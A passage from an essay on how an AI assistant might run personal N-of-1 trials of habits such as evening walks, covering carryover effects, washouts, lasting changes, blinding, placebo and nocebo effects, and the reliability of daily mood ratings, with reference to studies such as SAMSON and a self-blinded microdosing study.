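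| Comparison | Days with a walk | Days without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | b₀ + 1.0 | b₀ + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A coin toss each day | b₀ + 1.25 | b₀ + 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Always walking against never | b₀ + 1.5 | b₀ | 1.5 |

Under strict alternation, every day without a walk follows a day with one and gets its leftover benefit. With a coin toss, half of the days in each condition follow a walk, so the leftover benefit cancels out and only the same-day effect remains. If she is deciding whether to make walking a habit, she needs the 1.5 figure. Alternation gives the most precise answer in the earlier table, but here it misses two thirds of the effect.

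Longer periods bring the measured difference closer to 1.5. With alternating blocks of L days, it is 1.5 − 1/L, or about 1.36 for weekly switches. Leaving out the first day of each block gives exactly 1.5. The assistant could instead toss a coin each day and estimate b₁ and b₂ separately. Their sum would be 1.5 on average, but with 30 days its standard error would be about 0.77 points instead of 0.55.

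Lasting effects can also be harmful. A hard run might add 1.0 point that day and subtract 0.5 points the next day, when her legs are sore. Strict alternation would then show a benefit of 1.5 points, although running every day would add only 0.5.

The effect of a walk may itself depend on whether she walked the day before. Daza adds a term for this:

Yₜ = β₀ + β_A·Aₜ + β_co·Aₜ₋₁ + β_Aco·Aₜ·Aₜ₋₁ + noise.

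If she tosses a coin each day, the personal effect is β_A + 0.5·β_Aco. The coefficient β_co drops out for the same reason that b₂ did in the table. Suppose a walk after a day off adds 1.0 point, but a second walk in a row adds only 0.4 because the route has become dull. Then β_A is 1.0, β_Aco is −0.6, and the personal effect is 0.7. If the assistant had scheduled walks on 80% of days, it would have found an effect of about 0.5. Both figures are correct, because the measured effect depends on the schedule as well as the person.

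*Person as Population* gives a more extreme example with three-day periods. A treatment raises the outcome by 5 points throughout the first period. If the person continues it, the effect falls from 5 to 2 to 1 over the second period, then stays there. A trial that always switched back to the other condition after one period, and left enough time for recovery, would measure 5 every time. The person might then adopt the treatment permanently and gain only 1 point. An assistant could guard against this by testing the better habit for at least one long stretch before recommending it for the year.

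Some effects build up slowly. A regular bedtime may do little in the first week because the user still lies awake, but help in the third. For this reason, researchers who use single-case designs often compare only the later part of each phase.

### Waiting for an effect to fade, or modelling it

Senn's tutorial recommends an adequate washout and, if necessary, measuring only towards the end of each period, because the alternatives rest on implausible assumptions. *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (2024) also says that designing a study to avoid carryover is simpler than modeling it. But washouts leave less data to analyze. If the assistant ignores the first three days of every week, the eight-week trial keeps only 16 days per condition, and its standard error rises from 0.40 to 0.53 points even if the days are independent.

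Liao and colleagues prefer to model the carryover, because long trials put people off. Their distributed-lag model gives each recent day its own effect:

Yₜ = μ + β₀Xₜ + β₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + β₇Xₜ₋₇ + εₜ.

Here X is 1 on days with the treatment, β₀ is the immediate effect, and the sum of the other seven coefficients is the total carryover. The noise εₜ can be autocorrelated. The coefficients are hard to separate when the treatment stays the same for weeks, because each day's condition is then nearly always the same as the previous day's. The model therefore assumes that neighbouring days have similar effects and that effects shrink as days pass.

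They tested the model on simulated trials of 120 days. In one set, the total effect was 10, about as large as the daily noise, and 4.7 of it was carryover. When the conditions switched every 30 days, the typical error was 3.9 for the total and 3.2 for the carryover. These errors were smaller than those of most of the alternatives, but still large for four months of data. Switching every 15 days made the estimates more accurate.

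The model's results for the two cancer survivors depended on its assumptions. Each patient sat in front of a bright white light for half an hour every morning during six of the 12 weeks, and in front of a dim red one during the other six. For one patient, the estimated total effect of the bright light was −0.01 points on the depression scale when the model assumed that each day's noise depended only on the previous day. When the model let the noise depend on the previous seven days, the estimate became −0.52, an improvement of about half a point, and its 90% interval just excluded zero.

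Technology companies have studied the same trade-off because they often switch a whole ride-hailing market between two versions of a service. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) derives the best random schedule for a given length of carryover and shows how to estimate that length from data. An assistant can collect far less data from one user than a company can from a market, and the user may not know whether the effect of a good walk lasts until the morning or until the weekend. Estimates of carryover from other users could help the assistant choose the first schedule.

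### Changes that nobody can undo

Washouts and lag models assume that the effect fades eventually, but many of the best things an assistant could do for someone would last.

Suppose an assistant teaches a user a breathing exercise in week 1 that permanently raises her mood by half a point. Her ratings then stay high in every later week, and the trial shows no effect. Insights can last too. A woman who realises that she puts off her novel because she is afraid of her sister's opinion will still know it after the washout. Relationships and habits may also persist. Walks may lead to a friendship with a neighbour, and after four weeks of walking, someone may no longer want to stop.

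This would bias an assistant that relied on reversible trials towards short-lived benefits. A nightly compliment or an episode of a favourite series helps only while it continues, so it can score well. Teaching and introductions would look useless because their benefits continue after they end. The last section noted that repeated switching gives an assistant little reward for lasting manipulation, but for the same reason it gives little reward for lasting help.

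If a change can happen only once, the assistant can still choose its date at random. It might pick one of 20 possible days to teach the exercise, and later compare the ratings before and after each of those days. If the exercise does nothing, the chance that the biggest rise falls on the chosen day is 1 in 20. The user would need to record many ratings before and after, and something else that happened in the same week could still cause the rise.

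The staggered starts of a multiple-baseline design reduce that risk. Researchers can combine this design with reversals, and Daza cites a study that did so with eight adults who had severe intellectual disabilities and impaired senses and movement. In some phases, a computer played each person a favourite clip for ten seconds whenever it detected a response. In another phase, the clips played continuously, to test whether the clips alone would have the same effect. The participants responded more often when the clips depended on their responses. The last phase also showed signs of a practice effect, so the earlier phases seem to have had some lasting effect even with this design.

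If a change has both a permanent part and a reversible part, an assistant could also test the reversible part separately. It could teach the breathing exercise once, then decide at random each day whether to remind the user to do it. This would show whether the reminders help, but not whether learning the exercise did. To find that out, a company would have to compare people who had learned it with people who had not, which would again give only a group average.

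### Two weeks without AI

A recent experiment suggests that using an assistant may itself have effects that outlast a washout. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices.

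Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. Some effects took time to appear. The gap in daily social contacts widened over the fortnight, and the 14-day group felt more competent and more in control of their lives only at the follow-up. There was no significant effect on mood or broader measures of wellbeing at either point.

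The lasting difference isn't clear evidence of carryover, because people in the 14-day group said at the follow-up that they were still using AI less than the others. For some of them, the treatment may have continued. Usage records from the 326 people who shared them also showed lower use in the 14-day group, but the difference wasn't significant. The follow-up reached 76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the one-day group, and the lasting difference might have been larger or smaller if the missing people had answered.

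Whatever its cause, such persistence would spoil an ordinary N-of-1 trial. Suppose one user alternated between two weeks without her assistant and two weeks with it, and her loneliness followed the averages in this experiment. Her loneliness would fall during the weeks without the assistant and stay at least that low after she got it back. The trial would suggest that giving up the assistant had no effect on her loneliness, or even that having it back made her less lonely. A two-week washout wouldn't solve this, because people who have started asking their colleagues for help may keep doing so.

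Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing groups, so their result is an average and can't show whose loneliness fell. Someone who wants to know how the assistant affects her own loneliness would do better to record ratings for a month, then give up the assistant once, for a month or more, and see whether her ratings change. Even then, an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would be far too small to see in one person's ratings.

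## Can benefit be told apart from expectation? Blinding and placebo effects

Someone who gives up her assistant for a month knows she has done so, and she probably has expectations about how it will affect her. More data won't remove the resulting expectancy effect, because the expectation returns every time she switches. Blinding deals with much of this problem in drug trials, but it is hard to apply to most of what an assistant would suggest.

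### How a drug trial hides the condition

In a blinded N-of-1 trial, a pharmacist prepares the drug and a placebo as identical tablets and numbers the bottles in random order. Someone who never meets the patient keeps the list of which bottles contain the drug. If the doctor doesn't know the order either, the trial is double-blind, and the doctor can't sound more hopeful in the weeks on the drug. The patient expects the same from all the tablets, so the effect of expectation cancels out when the researchers subtract the average result on the placebo from the average on the drug.

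It cancels out only if she can't guess what she is taking. Suppose that believing she is on the drug raises her rating by k points, and that she guesses correctly a fraction g of the time in each condition. She then believes she is on the drug in a fraction g of the drug periods and 1 − g of the placebo periods, so her expectation adds

k × (2g − 1)

to the measured difference. If her guesses are no better than a coin toss, g is 0.5 and expectation adds nothing. If 70% of them are right, it adds 0.4k. Someone who goes for a walk knows that she is walking, so g is 1 and the result includes the whole of k.

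A walk can't be disguised the way a drug can be hidden in a capsule. A gratitude journal is no easier to disguise, since it is supposed to work by having a person think about the things she is grateful for as she writes them down. An assistant could replace a supportive conversation with a dull one as a placebo, but she would probably notice. If she didn't, the dull conversation might help her for the same reasons as the supportive one.

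### Twelve months of tablets

SAMSON, a British trial of statins, which lower cholesterol, is a good example of what blinding can achieve. Its first results came out in 2020, and *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) is the full report. The trial recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of symptoms, most often muscle ache, that began within two weeks of the first tablet. Each participant received 12 bottles, one for each month, in random order. Four contained a statin, four contained a placebo and four were empty. Participants scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 on a phone every day, and they could stop a month's tablets early if symptoms became intolerable.

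| Type of month | Average symptom score |
|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 |
| Placebo | 15.4 |
| Statin | 16.3 |

A harmful effect of expectation is called a nocebo effect. The researchers measured it with a ratio:

(placebo − no tablets) / (statin − no tablets) = (15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9.

The placebo reproduced about 90% of the symptoms that people had on statins. Participants stopped their tablets early in 22% of statin months and 17% of placebo months. Within three days of stopping, their symptom scores fell by more than half on 50% of occasions with the statin and 60% with the placebo. Patients and doctors would normally take such a quick recovery as evidence that the drug had caused the symptoms.

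Without the empty bottles, SAMSON couldn't have shown whether the placebo itself caused symptoms. StatinWISE, a similar trial described in *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, gave 200 patients three two-month periods on a statin and three on a placebo. Their symptoms were about equally bad on both, but the trial had no tablet-free periods, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the placebo had caused any of them. In SAMSON, one participant had intense symptoms all year, with or without tablets. Another had almost none in any month, although statins had seemed intolerable before the trial.

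The 90% is an average and rather uncertain. The difference of 0.9 points between statin and placebo wasn't significant (p = 0.39), but the data would also fit a true difference of up to about 3 points, in which case the drug itself would cause a third of the symptoms. Howard and colleagues originally planned to calculate a ratio for each participant. This failed because some people had no more symptoms on statins than without tablets, which meant dividing by a number close to zero. The individual ratios averaged 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62 to 67, so even a year of daily scores and identical tablets didn't give each person a usable ratio.

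Participants discussed their own results with a doctor and a nurse, and six months after the trial 30 of the 60 were taking statins again. There was no comparison group, so some might have restarted anyway, but none had intended to when they joined.

### Blinding oneself at home

SAMSON needed a specially manufactured placebo, but Szigeti, Kartner and colleagues (2021), in *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing*, found a way for people to blind themselves at home. They recruited people who already planned to microdose with their own drugs. Microdosing means regularly taking 10–20% of a normal dose of a psychedelic drug such as LSD, often in the hope of better mood or creativity.

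Participants filled some opaque capsules with microdoses and left others empty. They sorted the capsules into eight weekly envelopes, put a QR code in each, shuffled the envelopes and drew four by a set procedure. Each week they opened one envelope and scanned its code, so the researchers knew what the capsules contained but the participants did not. Depending on the draw, each person got four weeks with microdoses, four weeks of placebo only, or two of each. The microdose weeks also included empty capsules on some days.

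Of the 240 people who started, 191 finished. After the four weeks, the full microdose group reported better wellbeing, life satisfaction and mindfulness, and less paranoia. The placebo group also improved on mindfulness and paranoia, and the two groups didn't differ significantly on any of these measures. The microdose group gained 2.5 points more than the placebo group on the wellbeing scale, with a margin of error of 5.6, so a modest benefit is still possible.

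In the daily ratings, mood averaged about 60 on placebo days and was 4.6 points higher on microdose days. But participants correctly guessed what they had taken 72% of the time. Someone guessing at random, knowing that three quarters of the capsules were empty, would have been right about 62% of the time. When Szigeti and colleagues took the guesses into account, the difference in mood fell to 1.5 points and was no longer significant. They also compared days on which people had taken the same thing but guessed differently. In 21 of 22 such comparisons, scores were significantly better when people believed they had taken a microdose. One participant who had noticed more vivid colours on some days turned out to have taken only empty capsules.

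### When a real benefit breaks the blind

Participants guessed after giving their ratings, so some may have guessed "microdose" because they were having a good day. In a later survey, 86% said that before anyone asked, they had already been thinking about what they had taken, which makes it less likely that good days explain all of the guesses.

Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023), in *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’*, distinguish two ways people correctly guess which treatment they received. In "malicious" unblinding, a side effect reveals the treatment, and positive expectations then improve the ratings. In "benign" unblinding, people guess correctly because the treatment has made them noticeably better.

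Their method for handling the malicious kind groups the ratings by treatment and by which treatment people guessed they were taking, then draws new samples in which only half of the guesses are right. They tested it on simulated trials of a drug that did nothing, in which people felt better if they thought they were taking it. The usual analysis found a significant effect in 78% of these trials, compared with 3% after the adjustment. When they applied the method to the first week of the microdosing data, the difference in mood fell from 6.4 to 2.7 points and was no longer significant. The difference in energy fell from 11.5 to 6.8 points but remained significant, so the drug may have made people feel a little more energetic.

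The adjustment can hide a real benefit if the unblinding is benign. Suppose a capsule works, and a woman has 7 good days out of 10 when she takes it but only 3 out of 10 when she takes an empty one. She guesses "active" on every good day and "empty" on every bad day, so she is right 70% of the time. The days on which she guessed "active" were all good and the others were all bad, whichever capsule she took, so comparing days with the same guess would show no effect.

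A researcher can look for signs of whether participants recognized a treatment by its benefits or by its other effects. When Szigeti and colleagues asked participants how they had recognized the microdoses, 55% named bodily or perceptual sensations, such as muscle tension, and 23% named psychological benefits. An assistant running a blinded trial could also ask the user to guess the treatment early in the day, before any benefit has had time to appear, and to say how sure they are.

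Repeated switching gives people practice at guessing which condition they are in. In *Effects of psilocybin microdosing on awe and aesthetic experiences*, 30 people each spent one block on microdoses and another on placebo. After the first block, 20 guessed correctly, and after the second, 23 did. The increase is too small to show that practice helped, but a person who switches eight times will have more chances to learn what each condition feels like. According to Szigeti and colleagues, researchers report how well blinding worked in only 2–7% of trials in fields such as pain and psychiatry, and blinding failed in about half of the trials that tested it.

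### What people expect from an AI

A user may also expect a habit to help because an AI suggested it. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told volunteers that an AI would watch them through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, but there was no AI. In their second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with its help and 21 without. They solved 61% either way, but afterwards they still thought they had done better with the AI. The effect is not entirely reliable, since in the first experiment, which compared separate groups, the same story made no significant difference to how people rated their performance.

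Expectation can also change what an AI does. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes an experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues, in which 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about its users, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive them. In these groups, 88%, 79% and 44% of people, respectively, believed what they were told. Those who expected a caring chatbot rated its advice more highly. They also wrote to it more warmly and received warmer replies, so their conversations became more positive as they went on. The effects were stronger with GPT-3, an early large language model, than with ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. People who expected more from GPT-3 may therefore have rated it more highly partly because they had better conversations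 with it. This makes an evening chat with an AI even harder to test than an evening walk, which stays much the same whatever the user expects.

A more recent experiment found that high expectations didn't significantly affect people's ratings. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and told them that an AI would help steer it in some rounds. Their expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Afterwards, they didn't rate the mouse as significantly easier to use or the task as less work, and they were no faster or more accurate. In interviews, many still said the AI had made the pointer smoother or quicker. The sample was too small to detect modest effects, and von Felten and colleagues suggest people may know mice too well to misjudge them. Mood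 is harder to judge, so this result is only mildly reassuring for a trial of walks.

People may also expect less of an AI, particularly when they want sympathy. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues showed people AI-written replies and varied who had supposedly written them. Hebrew University's summary says that across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, people found identical messages more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as less empathic and less reliable if its label mentioned AI, even alongside a human doctor. These differences were small, just over a quarter of a standard deviation. A user might therefore expect a lot from an AI's exercise plan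 but little from its sympathy, and an assistant couldn't correct for both expectations with one fixed adjustment.

### An app against a waiting list

Expectation could explain some of the results of the trial of Flourish, the wellbeing app. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* reports that researchers randomly assigned 486 students either to a waiting list or to get the app, with instructions to use it at least twice a week. Over six weeks, the app group improved more on loneliness, belonging and resilience. By the end, their positive emotions were about a third of a standard deviation higher than the waiting group's. Mindfulness fell in the waiting group but stayed level in the app group. The trial found no significant effect on negative emotions, depression, anxiety or stress.

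Randomisation makes it unlikely that the app group was happier to begin with. But every student knew whether they had the app. App users had a reason to look for improvements, and students on the waiting list may have felt left out. The researchers, three of whom work for the company or advise it, acknowledge that a general feeling of support, or a wish to give the expected answers, could explain some of the effects. They also report that 58% of users mentioned better wellbeing when asked what using the app was like. This is weak evidence that the app itself helped, since people in the microdosing study described striking benefits from empty capsules.

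A comparison with a sham app would have been more informative. *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* pooled trials that used such digital placebos and found a small-to-moderate improvement in depressive symptoms among the people who received them. Not all of this was due to expectation, because people often join a trial when they feel worse than usual, and many would have improved without any app. To separate the effect of expectation from the improvement that would have happened anyway, a trial would also need a group with no app, for the same reason that SAMSON needed empty bottles.

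Kuta et al. (2026) tested a chatbot designed for therapy against a general-purpose chatbot and against no intervention. The therapy chatbot's users did slightly better on depression and anxiety, but the differences between groups weren't significant. The trial was small, so it doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

### What an assistant could hide from its user

An assistant can most easily blind a user to changes in its own behaviour. Suppose a user agrees beforehand, on carefully chosen terms, that the assistant may vary its tone or the timing of its reminders and tell her afterwards what it did. Each morning it randomly chooses a plain or warm tone. She knows a trial is under way, but not which tone she is getting that day.

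Blinding works only for differences she doesn't notice. In the microdosing study, people began to guess better than chance at about 12 micrograms of LSD, slightly less than the average dose they were taking. A change of tone that is too small to notice may also be too small to do much good. The assistant could ask her at the end of each day to guess which tone it had used, and learn which changes she doesn't notice.

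The assistant can also be blinded. The part of the software that asks for the nightly rating doesn't need access to the schedule, and without that access it can't sound more hopeful on walking nights. It would have to ask for the rating before anything else, because the user might mention her walk.

For the walk itself, the best substitute for a placebo is another activity that she expects to help about as much, such as half an hour of music. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a comparison of this kind. In it, 334 people discussed a randomly chosen topic with a chatbot, and 193 wrote journal entries on the same topics. The chatbot users were happier afterwards, especially if the topic was negative, such as guilt. The difference can't be due to the topic or simply to spending time thinking about it, but it could still be due to expectation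 if people thought the chatbot would help more than the journal.

An active comparison can also make a good habit look useless. If music lifts the user's mood as much as walking does, the trial will show no difference, although both help. She could add a third condition with neither walking nor music, but dividing the same eight weeks into three would raise the standard error of each comparison from 0.40 to 0.49 points.

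Kosch and colleagues recommend recording people's expectations before they start, which takes little effort and would at least show when to suspect that expectation explains a result. If the user's ratings rose by 0.6 points after she started walking, expectation is a poor explanation if she expected no change, but a plausible one if she expected a whole point. Researchers with many participants can adjust for differences in what people expected, but an assistant can't do that with one person who gave one forecast. She could make a new forecast every morning, but she may be more hopeful on mornings when she already feels well, which would make the effect of expectation hard to separate from her existing mood.

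She should also wait until the end for the results. If she learned after two weeks that walking was half a point ahead, she would expect more from it in the remaining six. Systems that report early "clues" would have this problem. So would bandit algorithms, because a user can tell which option is ahead from how often the assistant schedules it. Early warnings could also do harm. *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning* argues that pessimistic or mistaken messages to patients may produce nocebo effects. The assistant could hold back the averages and still let her drop anything she finds unpleasant, as SAMSON's participants could.

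The most informative method is probably to vary what the assistant says about an option separately from the option itself. Researchers have done something similar with relationship advice. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), they varied whether a human or a language model had written the advice, and separately whether the label named a human or a language model as the author. For the evening walks, the assistant could choose at random each week between an encouraging message and a plain one, and do the same for evenings at home. The averages might look like this:

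| | Encouraging message | Plain message |
|---|---|---|
| Evening walk | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Evening at home | 6.6 | 6.3 |

Walking adds 0.4 points whichever message she gets, and encouragement adds 0.3 points whatever she does. An assistant that always praised the walks and never the evenings at home would have compared 7.0 with 6.3 and reported that walking adds 0.7 points.

One user's data would rarely be this clear, because eight weeks is far too short to detect such small effects. A company could estimate the average effect of its messages across many users and warn each user about it. But the messages would change only part of what this user expects, since she had views about walking before the assistant said anything.

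Describing an intervention negatively may not remove the expectation that it will help. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), the placebo effect of a sham AI persisted when the researchers described the AI negatively. According to FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, people did better on a letter recognition task when they thought an AI was helping them, even if they had heard that it was unreliable and wouldn't improve their performance. An assistant therefore can't assume that plain wording leaves the user with no expectations.

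### Whether happiness from expectation counts

Suppose the user learns that 0.4 of the 0.7 points came from the walks and 0.3 from the encouragement. She is deciding whether to walk, and she will probably go on believing in walks after the trial, so the full 0.7 may be a better guide to how she will feel, as long as she really felt better and didn't just give higher ratings. Subtracting the 0.3 would make more sense in a drug trial, because patients want to know whether the ingredient justifies its cost and side effects.

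She still has a reason to find out where the benefit comes from. If most of it comes from hope, ten minutes on the balcony might do as much as half an hour of walking and leave her more time for her novel. SAMSON's participants had real symptoms, but learning that the statin was probably not the cause gave them a new choice.

A hedonist wouldn't subtract the effect of expectation, because a pleasant evening is equally pleasant whatever caused it, so perhaps the assistant should praise the walks to raise the user's expectations. *Leveraging expectation effects to improve outcomes* recommends that designers of digital mental health tools deliberately shape what patients expect, and says that expectancy effects in these tools are about as large as in face-to-face treatment. But big promises can backfire. In a video game study described by Kosch and colleagues, good reviews raised players' ratings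 of games they enjoyed but lowered their ratings of games they didn't. A hedonist assistant would have to consider how the user will feel when an ordinary walk is worse than described.

On a desire theory, the encouragement benefited her if she wanted more cheerful evenings. But if she wanted to find out what walking does for her, the assistant frustrated that wish by inflating the effect, even though she feels better. Desire theorists who count only well-informed wants would ask whether she would still want the encouragement if she knew what it was for. The assistant could tell her and see whether she turns it off.

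On objective-good theories that include knowledge, a person who benefits from a false belief is also worse off in one way for holding it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) discusses a stronger case, in which people feel loved or less alone because they falsely believe that a chatbot has feelings. Having a companion chatbot also made some users less motivated to see other people. Someone who believes friendship is good in itself would count that as a loss even if the users' mood ratings rose.

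The belief that walks help is different, because holding it can make it true. If the user enjoys her evenings more because she expects to, she is right that evening walks make her happier. She is wrong only if she thinks the exercise alone is responsible, and few people would mind that mistake much.

On any of these theories, a lasting benefit is better than one that fades in two weeks, but there is little evidence on how long benefits from expectation last. In the microdosing study, the placebo group's improvements in mindfulness and paranoia persisted four weeks after the last capsule. But the study had no group that took no capsules, so people may have improved for reasons other than expectation, such as having joined at a low point.

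It is also unclear whether a placebo benefit lasts once a person learns that it comes from expectation. Ten of the SAMSON participants who restarted statins after seeing their results had stopped taking tablets during the trial because of intolerable symptoms. If learning about a nocebo effect helped to remove it, learning about a placebo effect might remove that too, and an honest assistant would have to tell the person what it found. Some of the benefit may remain, and researchers have planned N-of-1 trials of placebos that patients know to be placebos.

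The user could test this on herself. After reading the result, she could keep walking for a few months, with only plain messages from the assistant and an occasional randomly chosen week off. If the walking weeks were still better, she would have little reason to care how much of the improvement was at first due to expectation.

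## Do daily ratings measure wellbeing?

If the ratings the user gives at nine each evening are still higher in the weeks she walks after a few months of the experiment, that doesn't prove her days are better. She may give higher ratings because she expects walking to help. Answering the same question every night may also change her answers, and her idea of a 7 may drift. Low ratings can mislead too, because some things that would do her a lot of good make the first few weeks worse.

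### What each measure picks up

The nightly rating is one of several measures an assistant could use.

| Measure | What it captures | How quickly it moves | Suits periods of a few days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood at random moments | How she feels as the day goes on | Within minutes | Yes, if she tolerates the interruptions |
| End-of-day rating | Her memory and judgement of the day | From day to day | Yes |
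| Life satisfaction scale | Her verdict on her life as a whole | Over months, mostly after big events | No |
| PERMA Profiler | Positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning, accomplishment | Probably over weeks or months | No |
| Later regret | Whether she still stands by a decision | Weeks to years afterwards | No |
| Signals from a wearable | Sleep, movement, heart rate | Within hours | Yes, but only for the body |
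| Text of her messages | Worries, distress, reliance on the assistant | From message to message | As a warning, not as a score |

*Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) points out that asking people at random moments relies least on memory and catches them in their ordinary surroundings. Random prompts also take more of the user's time. Over the eight-week trial, five half-minute prompts a day add up to 140 minutes, compared with about nine minutes for a ten-second nightly rating.

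Life satisfaction questions distinguish well between people in different circumstances, but they respond weakly to changes in one person's life. Kaiser and Prati (2025), in *Why you should measure subjective changes*, calculate that a person's income would typically have to grow more than tenfold to raise her score by one point. In a British survey that interviewed the same people every year, 37% of those whose score hadn't changed said they felt better or worse than the year before. The effect of evening walks would be unlikely to show up on such a scale within a week.

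Kaiser and Prati suggest asking people directly whether they have become more or less satisfied. In their three studies, events such as a new job or a divorce explained between 4 and 12 times as much of the variation in these answers as in the differences between successive satisfaction scores. The answers also depended less on the mood of the day. Such a question looks useful at the end of each month. In a trial of walking, though, the user knows what she changed, so her answer may mostly reflect her opinion of walking.

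Wearables avoid the rating scale, but they can end up measuring the treatment instead of its effect. A user's step count will rise in the walking weeks whether or not walking does her any good. Her sleep is more informative, although someone still has to decide how much an extra 20 minutes should count. Anderson and colleagues suggest that an assistant watch a user's messages for repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress, disrupted sleep and reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions. These are sensible warning signs, but they would make a poor wellbeing score, because a user can seem happier when she has only stopped telling the assistant about her problems.

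### Answering the same question every night

Measurement reactivity occurs when measuring people changes their answers or their feelings. Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Self-Reports*, recruited 2,305 people on a Monday and randomly assigned them to fill in a mood survey on both Tuesday and Wednesday or on Wednesday only. Among the 1,856 people left after dropouts and exclusions, those answering for the first time on Wednesday reported more anxiety than those who had answered before, averaging 2.36 compared with 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 5. In standard deviations, the gap was about a third for anxiety, a quarter for negative mood in general, and only 0.13 for positive mood. How lively and cheerful people felt did not differ significantly between the groups.

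The newcomers probably weren't more anxious. In a second experiment, with 1,879 people in the analysis, one group again started a day early, but nobody saw the anxiety questions until Wednesday. This time the two groups gave almost the same answers, so the difference in the first experiment seems to come from seeing the same questions twice, not from having taken a survey the day before. *Initial elevation bias in subjective reports* (2018) also concluded, from four field studies, that first answers are too high rather than later ones too low. But the effect doesn't always appear. *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* found little evidence of a consistent effect in seven studies that sampled people's moods during the day, and *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found no sign of it.

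This bias is a minor problem for the evening-walk trial, because an error of 0.34 points in the first night's rating moves the average of 28 nights by about 0.01. The bias matters much more when an assistant takes one rating before a change and one after it, because the first answer is one of only two ratings being compared. A few practice nights before the trial would remove most of the bias.

Boredom may distort the ratings more over eight weeks. Stone and colleagues describe a study of 706 adults who answered up to 42 prompts in a week and were finishing the questions 32% faster by the end. Some of that speedup is harmless practice, but in another week-long study the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8%. If the user types 7 out of habit on a fifth of her nights, whatever the day was like, a true effect of 0.3 points will look like 0.24.

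Rating her mood could also change it, by making her pay attention to it. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* found that people became clearer about what they were feeling as the study went on. *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* detected no change in mood or depressive symptoms after a week of questions, but mentions studies of two to six weeks that did find reactivity. The assistant asks its question in every week of the trial, so any steady effect of being asked cancels out of the comparison. Strictly speaking, the result then applies to her while she reflects on her day every evening, which she may stop doing when the trial ends.

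### When a 7 stops meaning 7

A response shift is a change in the standards by which someone answers. For example, a woman who has been through a painful childbirth may afterwards give a lower score to the same backache, because her idea of a 10 has changed. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, describe this with a simple formula,

reported score = (h − k) / d,

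where h is how satisfied the person really is, measured on her original scale, k is how far the whole scale has moved up, and d is how much it has stretched. At first k is 0 and d is 1. If her true satisfaction stays at 8 while her scale stretches by a tenth, she reports 7.3. If the scale moves up by two points instead, she reports 6.

Prati and Senik looked for shifts in what people mean by the numbers, using American polls that asked people to rate both their present lives and their lives five years earlier. The average rating of present life rose from 6.58 in 1959 to 6.81 in 1964, a gain of 0.23 points. But the people polled in 1964 rated their lives of five years before at 5.92, so by their own account they had gained 0.89. Errors in memory explain only a little of this discrepancy. When Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to recall how their lives had been two weeks earlier, the recalled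 ratings were on average 0.12 points lower than the original ones. Most of the rest could be a shift in what the numbers meant to people.

The other explanation is that people adapt to an improvement and actually stop feeling better for it. From 1959 to 2008, average income in the United States almost tripled, while life satisfaction showed no clear trend within any one series of polls. If Americans adapted, they ended up roughly as satisfied as they began. Prati and Senik estimate that if Americans instead changed how they used the rating scale, their satisfaction at least doubled. The ratings fit both explanations, and no study has conclusively distinguished between them.

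Adaptation is also less complete than people often suppose. Prati and Senik point out that a famous 1978 study found people paralysed in accidents to be significantly less happy than the comparison group, though less unhappy than one might have expected. The study is often said to show that they soon become as happy as everyone else.

In a trial with repeated switches, a slow drift in the user's standards affects both conditions and mostly cancels, but a shift that follows the condition can be mistaken for an effect. Suppose a user is testing whether it helps to walk with a neighbour whose husband has just died. In the weeks when they walk together, the user's own quarrels at work may seem trivial, so she rates ordinary days 7 instead of 6. She might call that a gain in perspective, but nothing else about her days has improved. Big events can also change how a person uses the scale permanently.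 *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, which asked 100 people in Britain how they chose their answers, found that major shocks seem to alter what the points mean. Many of those interviewed never used the top of the scale, which leaves less room for a good habit to raise their scores.

### The day as she lived it and as she remembers it

At nine in the evening, the user is rating the day mostly from memory. The volunteers in the cold-water experiment seemed to follow the peak-end rule. In its simplest form, the remembered value of an episode is the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end.

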